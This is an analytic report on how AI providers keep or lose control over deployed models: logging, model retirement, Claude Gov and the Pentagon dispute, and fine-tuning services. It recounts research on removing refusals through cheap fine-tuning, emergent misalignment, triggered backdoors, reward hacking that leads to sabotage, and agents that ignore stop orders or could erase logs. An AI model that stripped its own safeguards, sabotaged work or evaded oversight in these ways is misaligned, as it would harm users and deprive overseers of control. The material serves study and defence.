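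Without stored records, a provider can't search for misuse that shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason for the 30-day rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes a similar argument and mentions an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. A single request might not reveal this, because a monitor needs to see both the order to stop and the actions that came after it.

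Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, can't let a model provider keep their data. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore designed systems that leave the records in storage the customer controls, while automated monitors look for patterns across them. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the data but the customer controls the encryption keys. In Anthropic's design, alerts go to the customer's staff, who investigate them. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from autumn 2026.

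These designs suit a bank whose API key has been stolen, because the bank wants to find the thief. They are weaker when the customer misuses the model, because the people with full access to the evidence work for that customer. OpenAI would have to judge the case from an alert's category and severity unless the customer chose to share more.

### Who can reconstruct what an agent did

A conversation log still doesn't establish what happened on the customer's machine. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives an invented example. A financial advice firm builds an assistant on another company's model and gives it a tool for making transactions. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

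The firm has the logs, the prompts, the documents that the assistant consulted, the tool-call records and the results of its own policy checks. The model's provider has the weights and the training data. A regulator starts with the harmful outputs and whatever the firm hands over. (The paper calls the firm's position "grey-box" because it has the deployment records, though it sees none of the model's internal values.)

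In this story, poisoned fine-tuning data caused the behaviour. The provider can trace the behaviour to that data with high confidence, so it has the best evidence about why the model proposed a transaction. The firm has the best evidence about whether the transaction went through. It can also show that its policy checks ran as configured and that a suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator can show that the assistant was systematically harmful but can't establish why.

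The firm has that evidence only if it recorded it at the time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. Values in the chips' memory disappear first, followed by the full text the model received, which usually vanishes with the request unless somebody logs it. Tool-call records last longer if the scaffold saves them, which is increasingly common but not guaranteed.

In the ten-day example, the agent might also be able to erase the evidence. If the log is on a server where the agent has full permissions, one careless clean-up command could delete it. A copy on a machine the agent can't reach would preserve the evidence, but only the customer can arrange for one. If the provider has kept the conversation, that is a second record, but it contains only what the model proposed and what the customer's software returned.

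The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep some of these records. They must log events automatically so that investigators can reconstruct how a system functioned. An agent that maintains ordinary business software would probably not count as high-risk. The paper proposes a method that nobody has yet evaluated on a collection of real investigations, but its account of who has the tool records agrees with Anthropic's documentation, which places the command line and text editor in the customer's environment. Anthropic's desktop-control tool also stores its screenshots there.

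### Retiring models and endpoints

A provider can also withdraw a model from all its customers at once. OpenAI publishes the dates on which models will stop accepting requests through its standard API. It gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get only about two weeks. It can move faster if safety or legal compliance requires it. GPT-5 and o3 are due to shut down on 11 December 2026, and OpenAI recommends replacing both with GPT-6.1 Sol. If the software company started its ten-day job on GPT-5 on 5 December, the agent would lose its model on the seventh day.

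Retiring a model on a planned date is too slow to stop an attack, and it affects careful customers as much as careless ones. But agents that depend on the model stop getting responses even if no filter has flagged them or their owners have forgotten them. To restore an agent, its owner has to choose another model. If that is a newer model from the same provider, the agent also gets that model's safety training. Customers' fine-tuned variants shut down with the model they came from. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity.

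Retiring a model version can hinder the investigation of an incident. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's story, the regulator learns that the provider has updated the model since the incident, so tests on the current version may not explain what the earlier one did. They propose that providers issue a verifiable, dated record linking an observed behaviour to the exact model version and settings that produced it. The AI Act suggests a need for such records but does not yet define them.

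OpenAI's schedule also covers endpoints, the individual services within its API. For example, it ends new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027. A provider can remove a way of using its models by closing an endpoint, even while the models stay available. It can also require customers to use a particular endpoint, as OpenAI does by accepting tool calls to GPT-6 Astra only through its newer Responses API.

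When a provider closes a service, it sometimes keeps less of the scaffold than before. OpenAI scheduled a 30 November 2026 closure for Agent Builder, its product for assembling agents, and for a service that stored customers' reusable prompts. It told customers to move the stored prompts into their own application code. To replace Agent Builder, it recommended either agents inside ChatGPT or the Agents SDK, a software kit with which customers build and run the agent loop themselves.

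## What control is left when a closed model runs on the customer's machines?

A provider can stop an agent by closing an account only because the agent needs a response from the provider's machines at every step. Some customers can't accept that dependence, or can't let their data leave their own networks. For them, a developer can deliver a copy of the model to a cloud company or to an isolated network. The model remains closed because the public still can't download the weights, but the developer no longer runs the copy these customers use.

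The table compares the usual division of work. Contracts can change the details, particularly in a cloud marketplace.

| | Developer's own API | Cloud marketplace | Isolated government network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machines | The developer, or a cloud company working for it | The cloud company | The government or its contractor |
| Who holds the logs | The developer | The cloud company | The government or its contractor |
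| Who installs a new version | The developer | The cloud company, once the developer supplies it | The government or its contractor, after tests |
| Who can switch the model off | The developer | The cloud company, sometimes at the developer's request | The government or its contractor |

### When the cloud company does the monitoring

In a marketplace such as Amazon Bedrock, a business buys access to several developers' models from the cloud company that already runs its servers. The cloud company holds the account and sends the bill, so it may know the customer better than the developer does. It may also monitor for abuse, as Microsoft does for OpenAI models on Azure. The cloud company keeps the records that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule requires.

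Most of the seven levers still work in a marketplace, although the developer may have to ask someone else to use them. The main weakness is that no company has all the records. If an attacker spreads a job over Anthropic's own API and two clouds, each company sees only part of the pattern unless they share what they find.

A developer can also work through its partners to change how a model behaves. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

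### Claude on classified networks

Anthropic has much less control over the copies of Claude that the US military uses. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that Claude became available in late 2024 on a platform from the defence contractor Palantir, at security levels up to "secret". Since March 2025, the Department of Defense has used a special version, Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partners.

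Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and its role in deployment ends there. The delivered model is static. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software, so updating it means training a new model to replace it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before the military uses it. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human responses. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

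The district court describes what remains in Claude Gov of the commercial Claude's safety training, live safeguards and usage policy. Anthropic trains Claude Gov differently, partly because the commercial model may refuse to handle classified material. The only live safeguard left is a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy still applies as a contract, but Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it. If a contractor connected Claude Gov to a new tool or let it work unattended for a month, Anthropic couldn't tell from its own systems.

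### Two forbidden uses

By January 2026, the usage policy for military work was looser than the commercial one. It permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon had accepted these limits when it began using Claude Gov. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind.

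Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over his department. If Anthropic did not agree by 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain contracts and subcontracts. Officials gave Pentagon units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Congress passed one of the laws with Russian and Chinese companies in mind, and Anthropic knew of no earlier designation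 under it.

Several civilian agencies acted within days of Trump's order, and none of them needed Anthropic's cooperation. The personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks.

### Did Anthropic have an operational veto?

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, explained the designation in a memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic's "unreasonably restrictive terms" would give it an "operational veto". He also warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or back doors.

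In court papers in March and April, Anthropic denied having any such power. It stated in its 22 April brief that it has "no back door or remote kill switch" for a model inside a secure government network. Its staff can't log in to change or disable the model, and the company can't send changes to a running copy. If one of its engineers works on a deployed model, the Pentagon grants the access and supervises the work.

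This technical account comes largely from Anthropic's executives, but in the case before Lin, the government did not dispute that Anthropic lacked access after deployment. The government also changed its argument. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his second declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". In the separate appeal in Washington, however, Michael listed ways he said Anthropic could affect a model after delivery. Anthropic rejected these claims as baseless.

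The remaining technical worry was that Anthropic might deliver a new version that it had deliberately corrupted. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic would do this, and noted that many suppliers of government software could try the same thing. It also found nothing in the Pentagon's record explaining why testing before deployment would be inadequate. Testing has limits, because a model trained to misbehave only after a rare phrase could pass if nobody tried that phrase. But the Pentagon would face this problem with any closed model, even one whose developer accepted all the Pentagon's terms.

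Michael also said that Anthropic had asked for an "approval role" in military decisions. He later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Anthropic denies seeking an approval role and says it proposed contract language disclaiming an operational veto. A duty to call would have mattered legally, but if an officer didn't call, Anthropic could neither stop the model nor learn about the use from its own records.

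A model can still stop work without the developer intervening. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority of the Washington appeals court that ruled for the Pentagon in September, which described the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the contract dispute, could make it unreliable for military work.

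The lack of a kill switch doesn't resolve that concern, because if Claude's training makes it refuse an order, it will refuse on an isolated network too, and fixing this permanently may require a new model. But the Pentagon tests each model first, and Amodei said he knew of no case in which the usage restrictions had obstructed a military operation. The refusals at the CDC came from the commercial model, which Anthropic had not adapted for the agency's work.

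### What Anthropic knows about military use

On 3 January 2026, US special forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude through Palantir. According to Scientific American, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether this was true, and the question caused alarm at the Pentagon. Anthropic disputed that the executive meant to signal disapproval of any operation.

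The inquiry is good evidence that Anthropic couldn't see how the military was using its model, because it came before the lawsuits gave the company a reason to stress its lack of access. In its April brief, Anthropic said it can't directly see how the military uses the model, and the district court listed as undisputed that the company can't view the Pentagon's prompts.

Without logs, a developer can learn about a breach of its contract only if someone tells it, and asking can count against the developer. One reason Michael's memo gave for the increase in Anthropic's risk was that the company had asked questions about the use of its technology during active military operations. The district court noted that Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop that use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it.

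### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August, Lin struck down one and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also ruled against Trump's government-wide ban. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington reviewed the other designation, which it had refused to suspend in April. At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

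The two laws differ in wording. The definition before Lin covers an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts. The law before the appeals court uses "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control, even without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deceptive subversion, not the open enforcement of a contract.

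On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

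### What the developer can still decide

Anthropic decides how to train the model before delivery, and the resulting refusals still work on a network that Anthropic can't see. But they depend on what the model can tell from its input. A request to match names across two databases may look much the same whether the people are foreign soldiers or American protesters. The operator also writes the scaffold, chooses the tools and decides how long the model works without supervision.

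Only the contract covers those choices, and its terms can be hard to apply. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare limits what a model may do without a person, but people disagree about how much the person must do. Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that AI systems that produce long target lists for a person to approve fall outside the narrow definition of an autonomous weapon, even though they automate much of the targeting. Anthropic would need to know how carefully officers review such a list, and it could not determine that from any prompt logs it could demand.

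Enforcing a contract has also become riskier for companies that supply the Pentagon. Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor is a supply-chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits the department considers unreasonable. A company that keeps its restrictions may therefore lose the customer, as Anthropic did. Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports that OpenAI made a deal to supply the military after the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's $200 million contract.

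The developer can also refuse to supply the next version. The copy already in use can keep working for as long as its operator maintains the machines, but it will fall behind newer models, which can arrive quickly. Anthropic released two major models within twelve days in February 2026. The customer can respond by switching to a competitor, and a government may be able to compel delivery, as Hegseth threatened to do. But a more capable model can also give a customer a reason to resume talks. In April, while one designation was still in force, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Anthropic's new Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

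## What does a fine-tuning service let customers change, and does safety training survive it?

Anthropic can't reach a copy of Claude inside a classified network, but it did all the training before delivery. With a fine-tuning service, the provider still runs the model, but the customer supplies the last round of training and can therefore change the weights that make the model refuse requests. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly used these services to remove most of the refusals from commercial models, in one case for less than a dollar.

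### From uploaded examples to a private variant

An insurance company that wants a model to answer letters in the company's own style can use a fine-tuning service to train the model on its past letters. It could also describe the style in every prompt, but long prompts cost money and can fit only a limited number of examples.

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes the steps on its cloud. The insurer puts its examples in a file, with a letter and a good reply on each line. Microsoft requires at least ten examples and suggests starting with 50 good ones, but it recommends hundreds or thousands for a noticeable effect. The insurer then picks a base model, a training method and the number of epochs (full passes through the file). The job takes minutes to hours.

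After each epoch, the service saves a checkpoint, which is a working version of the model. When the job ends, the insurer can deploy any of the last three checkpoints. It pays an hourly fee for a deployed model whether or not anybody uses it. If no requests arrive for 15 days, Microsoft deletes the deployment but keeps the trained model, which the insurer can deploy again.

The steps on Google's cloud are similar. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, a finished job returns the new model's name and the address of an endpoint where the customer's software sends its requests. The insurer can use its private variant but doesn't receive the weights, so it can't run the variant on its own computers or move it to a competing cloud provider. It can train the variant further, because Google and Microsoft both let customers start another job from a tuned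 model.

### What the training does to the weights

The method in this example is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the customer's letter, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the example reply. p is the probability the model gives to each token of that reply, based on the letter and the tokens before it. The sum covers every token of every reply in the file. A token that the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds only about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The service calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, moves the weights in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times.

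The fine-tuning loss has no term for safety, so unless the provider adds its own safeguards, the model will keep refusing harmful requests only if the training happens not to change that behavior.

Most services don't retrain all the weights. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. Much of a model consists of large square tables of weights. A table with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million weights. LoRA learns two narrow tables, for example one with 8 columns and one with 8 rows, and adds their product to the large table. Together, the narrow tables contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the large table. Google Cloud calls such an addition an adapter and lets the customer choose its size. A larger adapter can learn more complicated tasks but needs more examples and time.

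### Training with a grader

Reinforcement fine-tuning suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing a good one, because the customer supplies questions and a grader, and the model produces the answers itself. A database query, for instance, can be checked by whether it returns the right records.

AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* describes a process in which the model writes several answers to each question and a grader gives each answer a score, called a reward. Group relative policy optimisation then compares each answer with the others to the same question. If the model writes eight queries and three return the right records, training makes queries like those three more likely and queries like the other five less likely.

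Google's version accepts up to 16 graders at once. A grader can compare the answer with a known solution, use another AI model to judge it, or run the customer's own program. This kind of training often needs only dozens to a few hundred questions. Google also offers preference tuning, in which the customer supplies pairs of answers and marks the better one in each pair.

Reinforcement fine-tuning can only strengthen something the model already does at least occasionally. AWS therefore advises customers whose model always scores zero to start with supervised fine-tuning.

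The method matters for agents because it can train many steps of reasoning, whereas supervised fine-tuning mostly teaches the model to copy finished answers. *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025* (Alicia Frame, 2025) announced an "agentic" form of the method on Microsoft's cloud for models that use tools. API customers already choose an agent's tools, and this service also lets them train the model to use those tools better.

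### Why a small update can weaken refusals

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Safety training comes later, is much shorter, and doesn't erase the knowledge needed to answer the requests the model declines. An update that removes the refusals therefore doesn't have to teach the model any chemistry or programming.

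The most direct evidence comes from open-weight models, because outsiders can examine their internals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models. A model's activations form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. In each model, the team found one direction in that space that separated requests the model refused from those it answered. When they erased this direction, the model mostly stopped refusing, and its other abilities hardly changed.

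*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of the answer in the models it examined. If a model began by refusing, it went on refusing, but if something made it begin by complying, it often continued to comply.

The loss formula helps explain why fine-tuning affects those first tokens so strongly. Suppose a model gives the first token of a helpful answer a probability of 0.01, because its safety training favours a refusal. If an example answer starts with that token, the token adds as much to the loss as 44 later tokens that the model predicts with a probability of 0.9. Much of the early fine-tuning therefore changes how answers begin. The rest of the answer needs little change, because the model could already write it.

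This account is plausible but incomplete. Developers of closed models may train refusals in other ways, and a single direction is probably a simplification even for open models. The account does fit the main pattern in the experiments on commercial services, where a little training removed refusals and left most other abilities intact.

### The first tests, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, and within weeks Qi, Zeng and colleagues had tested how it affected the model's safety. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), they gave the model 330 harmful requests before and after training and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The original model gave a clearly harmful answer to 1.8% of the requests. After training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, it did so for 88.8%.

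OpenAI gave some researchers early access to fine-tuning for GPT-4, its stronger model. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned it on 340 examples and got harmful answers 95% of the time. The fine-tuned model was about as useful as the original on ordinary tasks, so fine-tuning largely avoided the loss of quality that disguised prompts often cause.

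Pelrine and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 15 harmful examples could remove GPT-4's core safeguards. Their fine-tuned models also wrote misinformation about a public figure, gave out private email addresses and put malicious links into computer code. The malicious links are the most relevant to agents, because software may run the code before anybody reads it.

### Safety lost by accident

Qi, Zeng and colleagues also found that a customer can weaken a model's safety without meaning to. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and helpful answers that many developers used at the time, and its share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. The share for Meta's Llama 2 rose from 0.3% to 16.1% on the same data.

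Safety training teaches a model to balance helping against refusing. Fine-tuning the model on a file in which it always helps shifts that balance towards helping, even if every request in the file is harmless. The insurer's letters could have this effect too. Its fine-tuned model would probably keep most of its refusals, as GPT-3.5 did, but the insurer would have no reason to test for the ones that were lost.

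Pelrine and colleagues weakened GPT-4's safeguards with as few as 100 harmless examples, but the effect depends heavily on which examples are used. In *What Is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson trained a Llama 2 model on sets of 100 harmless examples. The model complied with fewer than 20% of harmful requests after training on randomly chosen examples, and with more than 70% after training on examples the team had selected as likely to damage safety. A person reading either set would have found nothing dangerous, so a customer can't judge the risk by looking for harmful content. The reliable check is to test the variant's refusals after training, which a business that wanted better letters may not think to do.

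### Near-maximum scores in 2025

The services in these early tests screened little of what customers uploaded. By 2025, OpenAI and Amazon checked training data for harmful content, so the old results were weak evidence about the newer services. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested the strongest models that outsiders could then fine-tune: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash from Google, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, available for fine-tuning through Amazon Bedrock. It also included a smaller set of tests on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

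The measure of harm was StrongREJECT, a set of 60 harmful requests in six categories. A separate AI model judges whether each answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. The combined score runs from 0 (useless to the person asking) to 1 (as useful as possible).

The team compared several kinds of fine-tuning. The strongest trained a model to become more susceptible to a jailbreak, and it scored near the maximum on models from all three companies. None of the strong jailbreak prompts the team tried without training reached 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash or 0.5 on the other models, while the best fine-tuning attacks reached 0.8 or more. Scores also varied widely with the form of training. On GPT-4o, a simpler fine-tuning attack scored around 0.35, and some of the others scored at least twice that.

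A training job on the closed models cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. GPT-4.1 was the newest OpenAI model in the study. An engineer needed ten minutes of work to produce a variant of it that refused almost nothing, and the whole process took less than an hour.

The team also tested the four main OpenAI models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge that covers dozens of school and university subjects. GPT-4.1 mini scored lower after every kind of fine-tuning. The other three scored about as well after the strongest attacks as they had before.

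Google's service did not screen training data at the time, so the Gemini scores show only how little training it took to break the models' refusals. The attack on OpenAI and Anthropic models also had to get past a check on the data, and it did. Better safety training in newer models did not solve the problem, because several newer models in the study were more vulnerable than older ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, was much more vulnerable than 1.5 Flash.

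Murphy and colleagues conclude that a company that releases a fine-tunable model should assume it has also released the model's "evil twin", with the same abilities and no safeguards. They want developers to show that even this twin couldn't cause severe harm. The advice is sound for anything that depends on trained refusals, since a safety argument shouldn't rely much on a limit that costs $50 to remove. The comparison is less exact for the provider's other powers, because the twin still runs on the provider's machines, where filters can check its answers and staff can shut it down.

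### Willingness and ability

A score near 1 means the model answered directly, in detail and with confidence. The StrongREJECT judge doesn't check whether the answer is correct or complete, so a variant could get a high score by giving fluent instructions for a weapon that would never work. Exam results are indirect evidence that the variants kept their abilities, but an exam in law or biology doesn't test whether someone could carry out a harmful plan with the model's help.

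Murphy and colleagues point this out themselves, and they consider it the key question now that the fine-tuned models answer almost everything. It is hard to settle because researchers can't try out the harmful instructions in the real world, and a public test with correct answers to dangerous questions could serve as a manual.

The studies also test only questions and answers. To break into a network, an agent has to choose commands, read the results, notice mistakes and keep going for hundreds of steps. A variant that no longer refuses may attempt this, because the same weights produce its answers and its tool calls. But training on short answers might make it worse at long tasks without lowering its exam scores. Those scores therefore don't show how well it would carry out an attack, or whether it is more dangerous than an ordinary agent whose user has split a forbidden job into innocent-looking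 pieces.

The tested models are also old. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and the companies have since released several generations of much more capable models. Newer safety training may withstand fine-tuning better, though the trend within the study gives no reason to assume so. A stronger model without refusals could do more harm than any that Murphy and colleagues tested.

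### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The experiments so far produced models that helped with harmful requests. In early 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning could also make a model behave badly when nobody had asked it to. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user, then asked it open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave what they called misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

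The team trained another variant to find out what the model had learned. It used the same kind of code, but this time the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That variant did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't explain the first variant's misalignment. One interpretation is that the first variant had learned to act like someone who deceives the user, and that this carried over to other subjects.

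This failure differs from the loss of refusals. The variant trained on insecure code still refused many harmful requests that a jailbroken model would have answered. It gave its bad answers to innocent questions, which a filter for dangerous requests isn't designed to block. In another experiment, the misbehaviour appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so a test without the trigger would have missed it.

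Several groups followed up on the result in 2025:

- *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reproduced it in open models as small as half a billion weights. With other kinds of narrow bad advice as training data, up to 40% of answers were misaligned. An adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough. For the 4,096-by-4,096 table described earlier, that would be 8,192 numbers.
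- OpenAI researchers, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a pattern in the model's activations that resembled a "toxic persona". The pattern became stronger in misaligned variants, and the researchers could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by changing it. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning.
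- *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, from Anthropic, studied a model that had learned to cheat the graders in some of the company's own coding tasks. The model went on to sabotage other work and to cooperate with malicious users. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved in some agent tasks.

Anthropic ran its experiment internally, not on a customer fine-tuning service, and first made sure the model knew about ways to cheat. The experiment is still relevant to reinforcement fine-tuning, where the customer writes the grader. If the grader accepts programs that only appear to work, training will favour such programs, and the model may learn more than how to pass one test. A customer who then checks the fine-tuned model with a few chat questions could miss the problem.

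It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary commercial use. The researchers chose data that taught the model to do something bad, and a typical business wouldn't. But a company might well train a model on its own old code, meaning no harm and not knowing how many security holes the code contains. The variant would be better than the original at the task the company tested.

### Who still offers fine-tuning

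OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that many of these experiments used. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never used fine-tuning. On 2 July, it also stopped accepting jobs from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI's schedule gives no reason for the change. A customer who quoted the company's email in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI might want to save money.

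Existing variants keep working until OpenAI retires the model they came from. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027, so a GPT-4.1 variant that a customer trains on 5 January will work for only nine days. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer with variants of GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money spent on them would be wasted.

Customers can fine-tune OpenAI's models for longer on Microsoft's cloud. The table shows which closed models each service lets customers fine-tune, according to the companies' latest lists and schedules from May to November 2026.

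| Service | Closed models | Who can train them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 models | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini models | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5, by reinforcement fine-tuning only | Customers whom Microsoft approves |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash | Cloud customers generally |
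| Amazon Bedrock | Several Amazon Nova and Titan models, and Claude 3 Haiku | Cloud customers generally |

In a February 2026 blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft advertised that from April it would be the only company to offer fine-tuning for those two models, and mentioned hundreds of customers and trillions of tokens. By June, it had extended the deadlines further. Customers who already fine-tune GPT-4.1 there can train new variants until at least 14 April 2027 and run them until 14 October that year, nine months after OpenAI shuts down its own. For new customers, training on the older OpenAI models was due to end in October 2026, when the base models retired.

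That leaves GPT-5 as the only closed OpenAI model on Microsoft's list that a new customer might still be able to train. Microsoft (2026) made reinforcement fine-tuning for it generally available in May, but each customer needs approval. The provider thus vets customers before giving them some of its ability to change the model.

Anthropic has limited fine-tuning to one old model, Claude 3 Haiku. When Amazon opened its service for fine-tuning the model in November 2024, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. In July 2026, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Amazon and Microsoft also fine-tune open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen for customers, who could download the same weights and train them elsewhere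 if the service closed.

Google, unlike OpenAI, has been expanding its fine-tuning service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that supervised fine-tuning became generally available for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. But the company released four main versions of Gemini 4 in those two months and announced no fine-tuning for any of them.

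Customers can't use any of the four companies' services to train the newest and strongest closed models, but some of the models they can train are still capable. In late November, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash was still the default model in CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and fixing security flaws in software. The newest Google model that Murphy and colleagues had tested was Gemini 2.0 Flash.

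## Can a provider offer fine-tuning and still stop its misuse?

A provider that hosts a fine-tuning service can screen the customer's training data, constrain the training, test the finished variant before anyone deploys it, and monitor the variant in use. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared defences from before, during and after training in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, and found that a defence built for one stage rarely stopped attacks from another. A provider that relies on a single check therefore takes a large risk. But every added check also applies to honest customers, such as the insurer that only wants better letters.

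### Screening the training data

Before training starts, a classifier reads the uploaded examples, and the provider rejects the file if too many look harmful. This check costs little to run and stops an attacker who simply uploads criminal requests with helpful answers. It also hinders a security firm whose legitimate examples contain malware. Every customer has to let the provider's software read the file, which may hold medical or financial records. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a Stanford policy brief, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) count such automated inspection as a privacy drawback.

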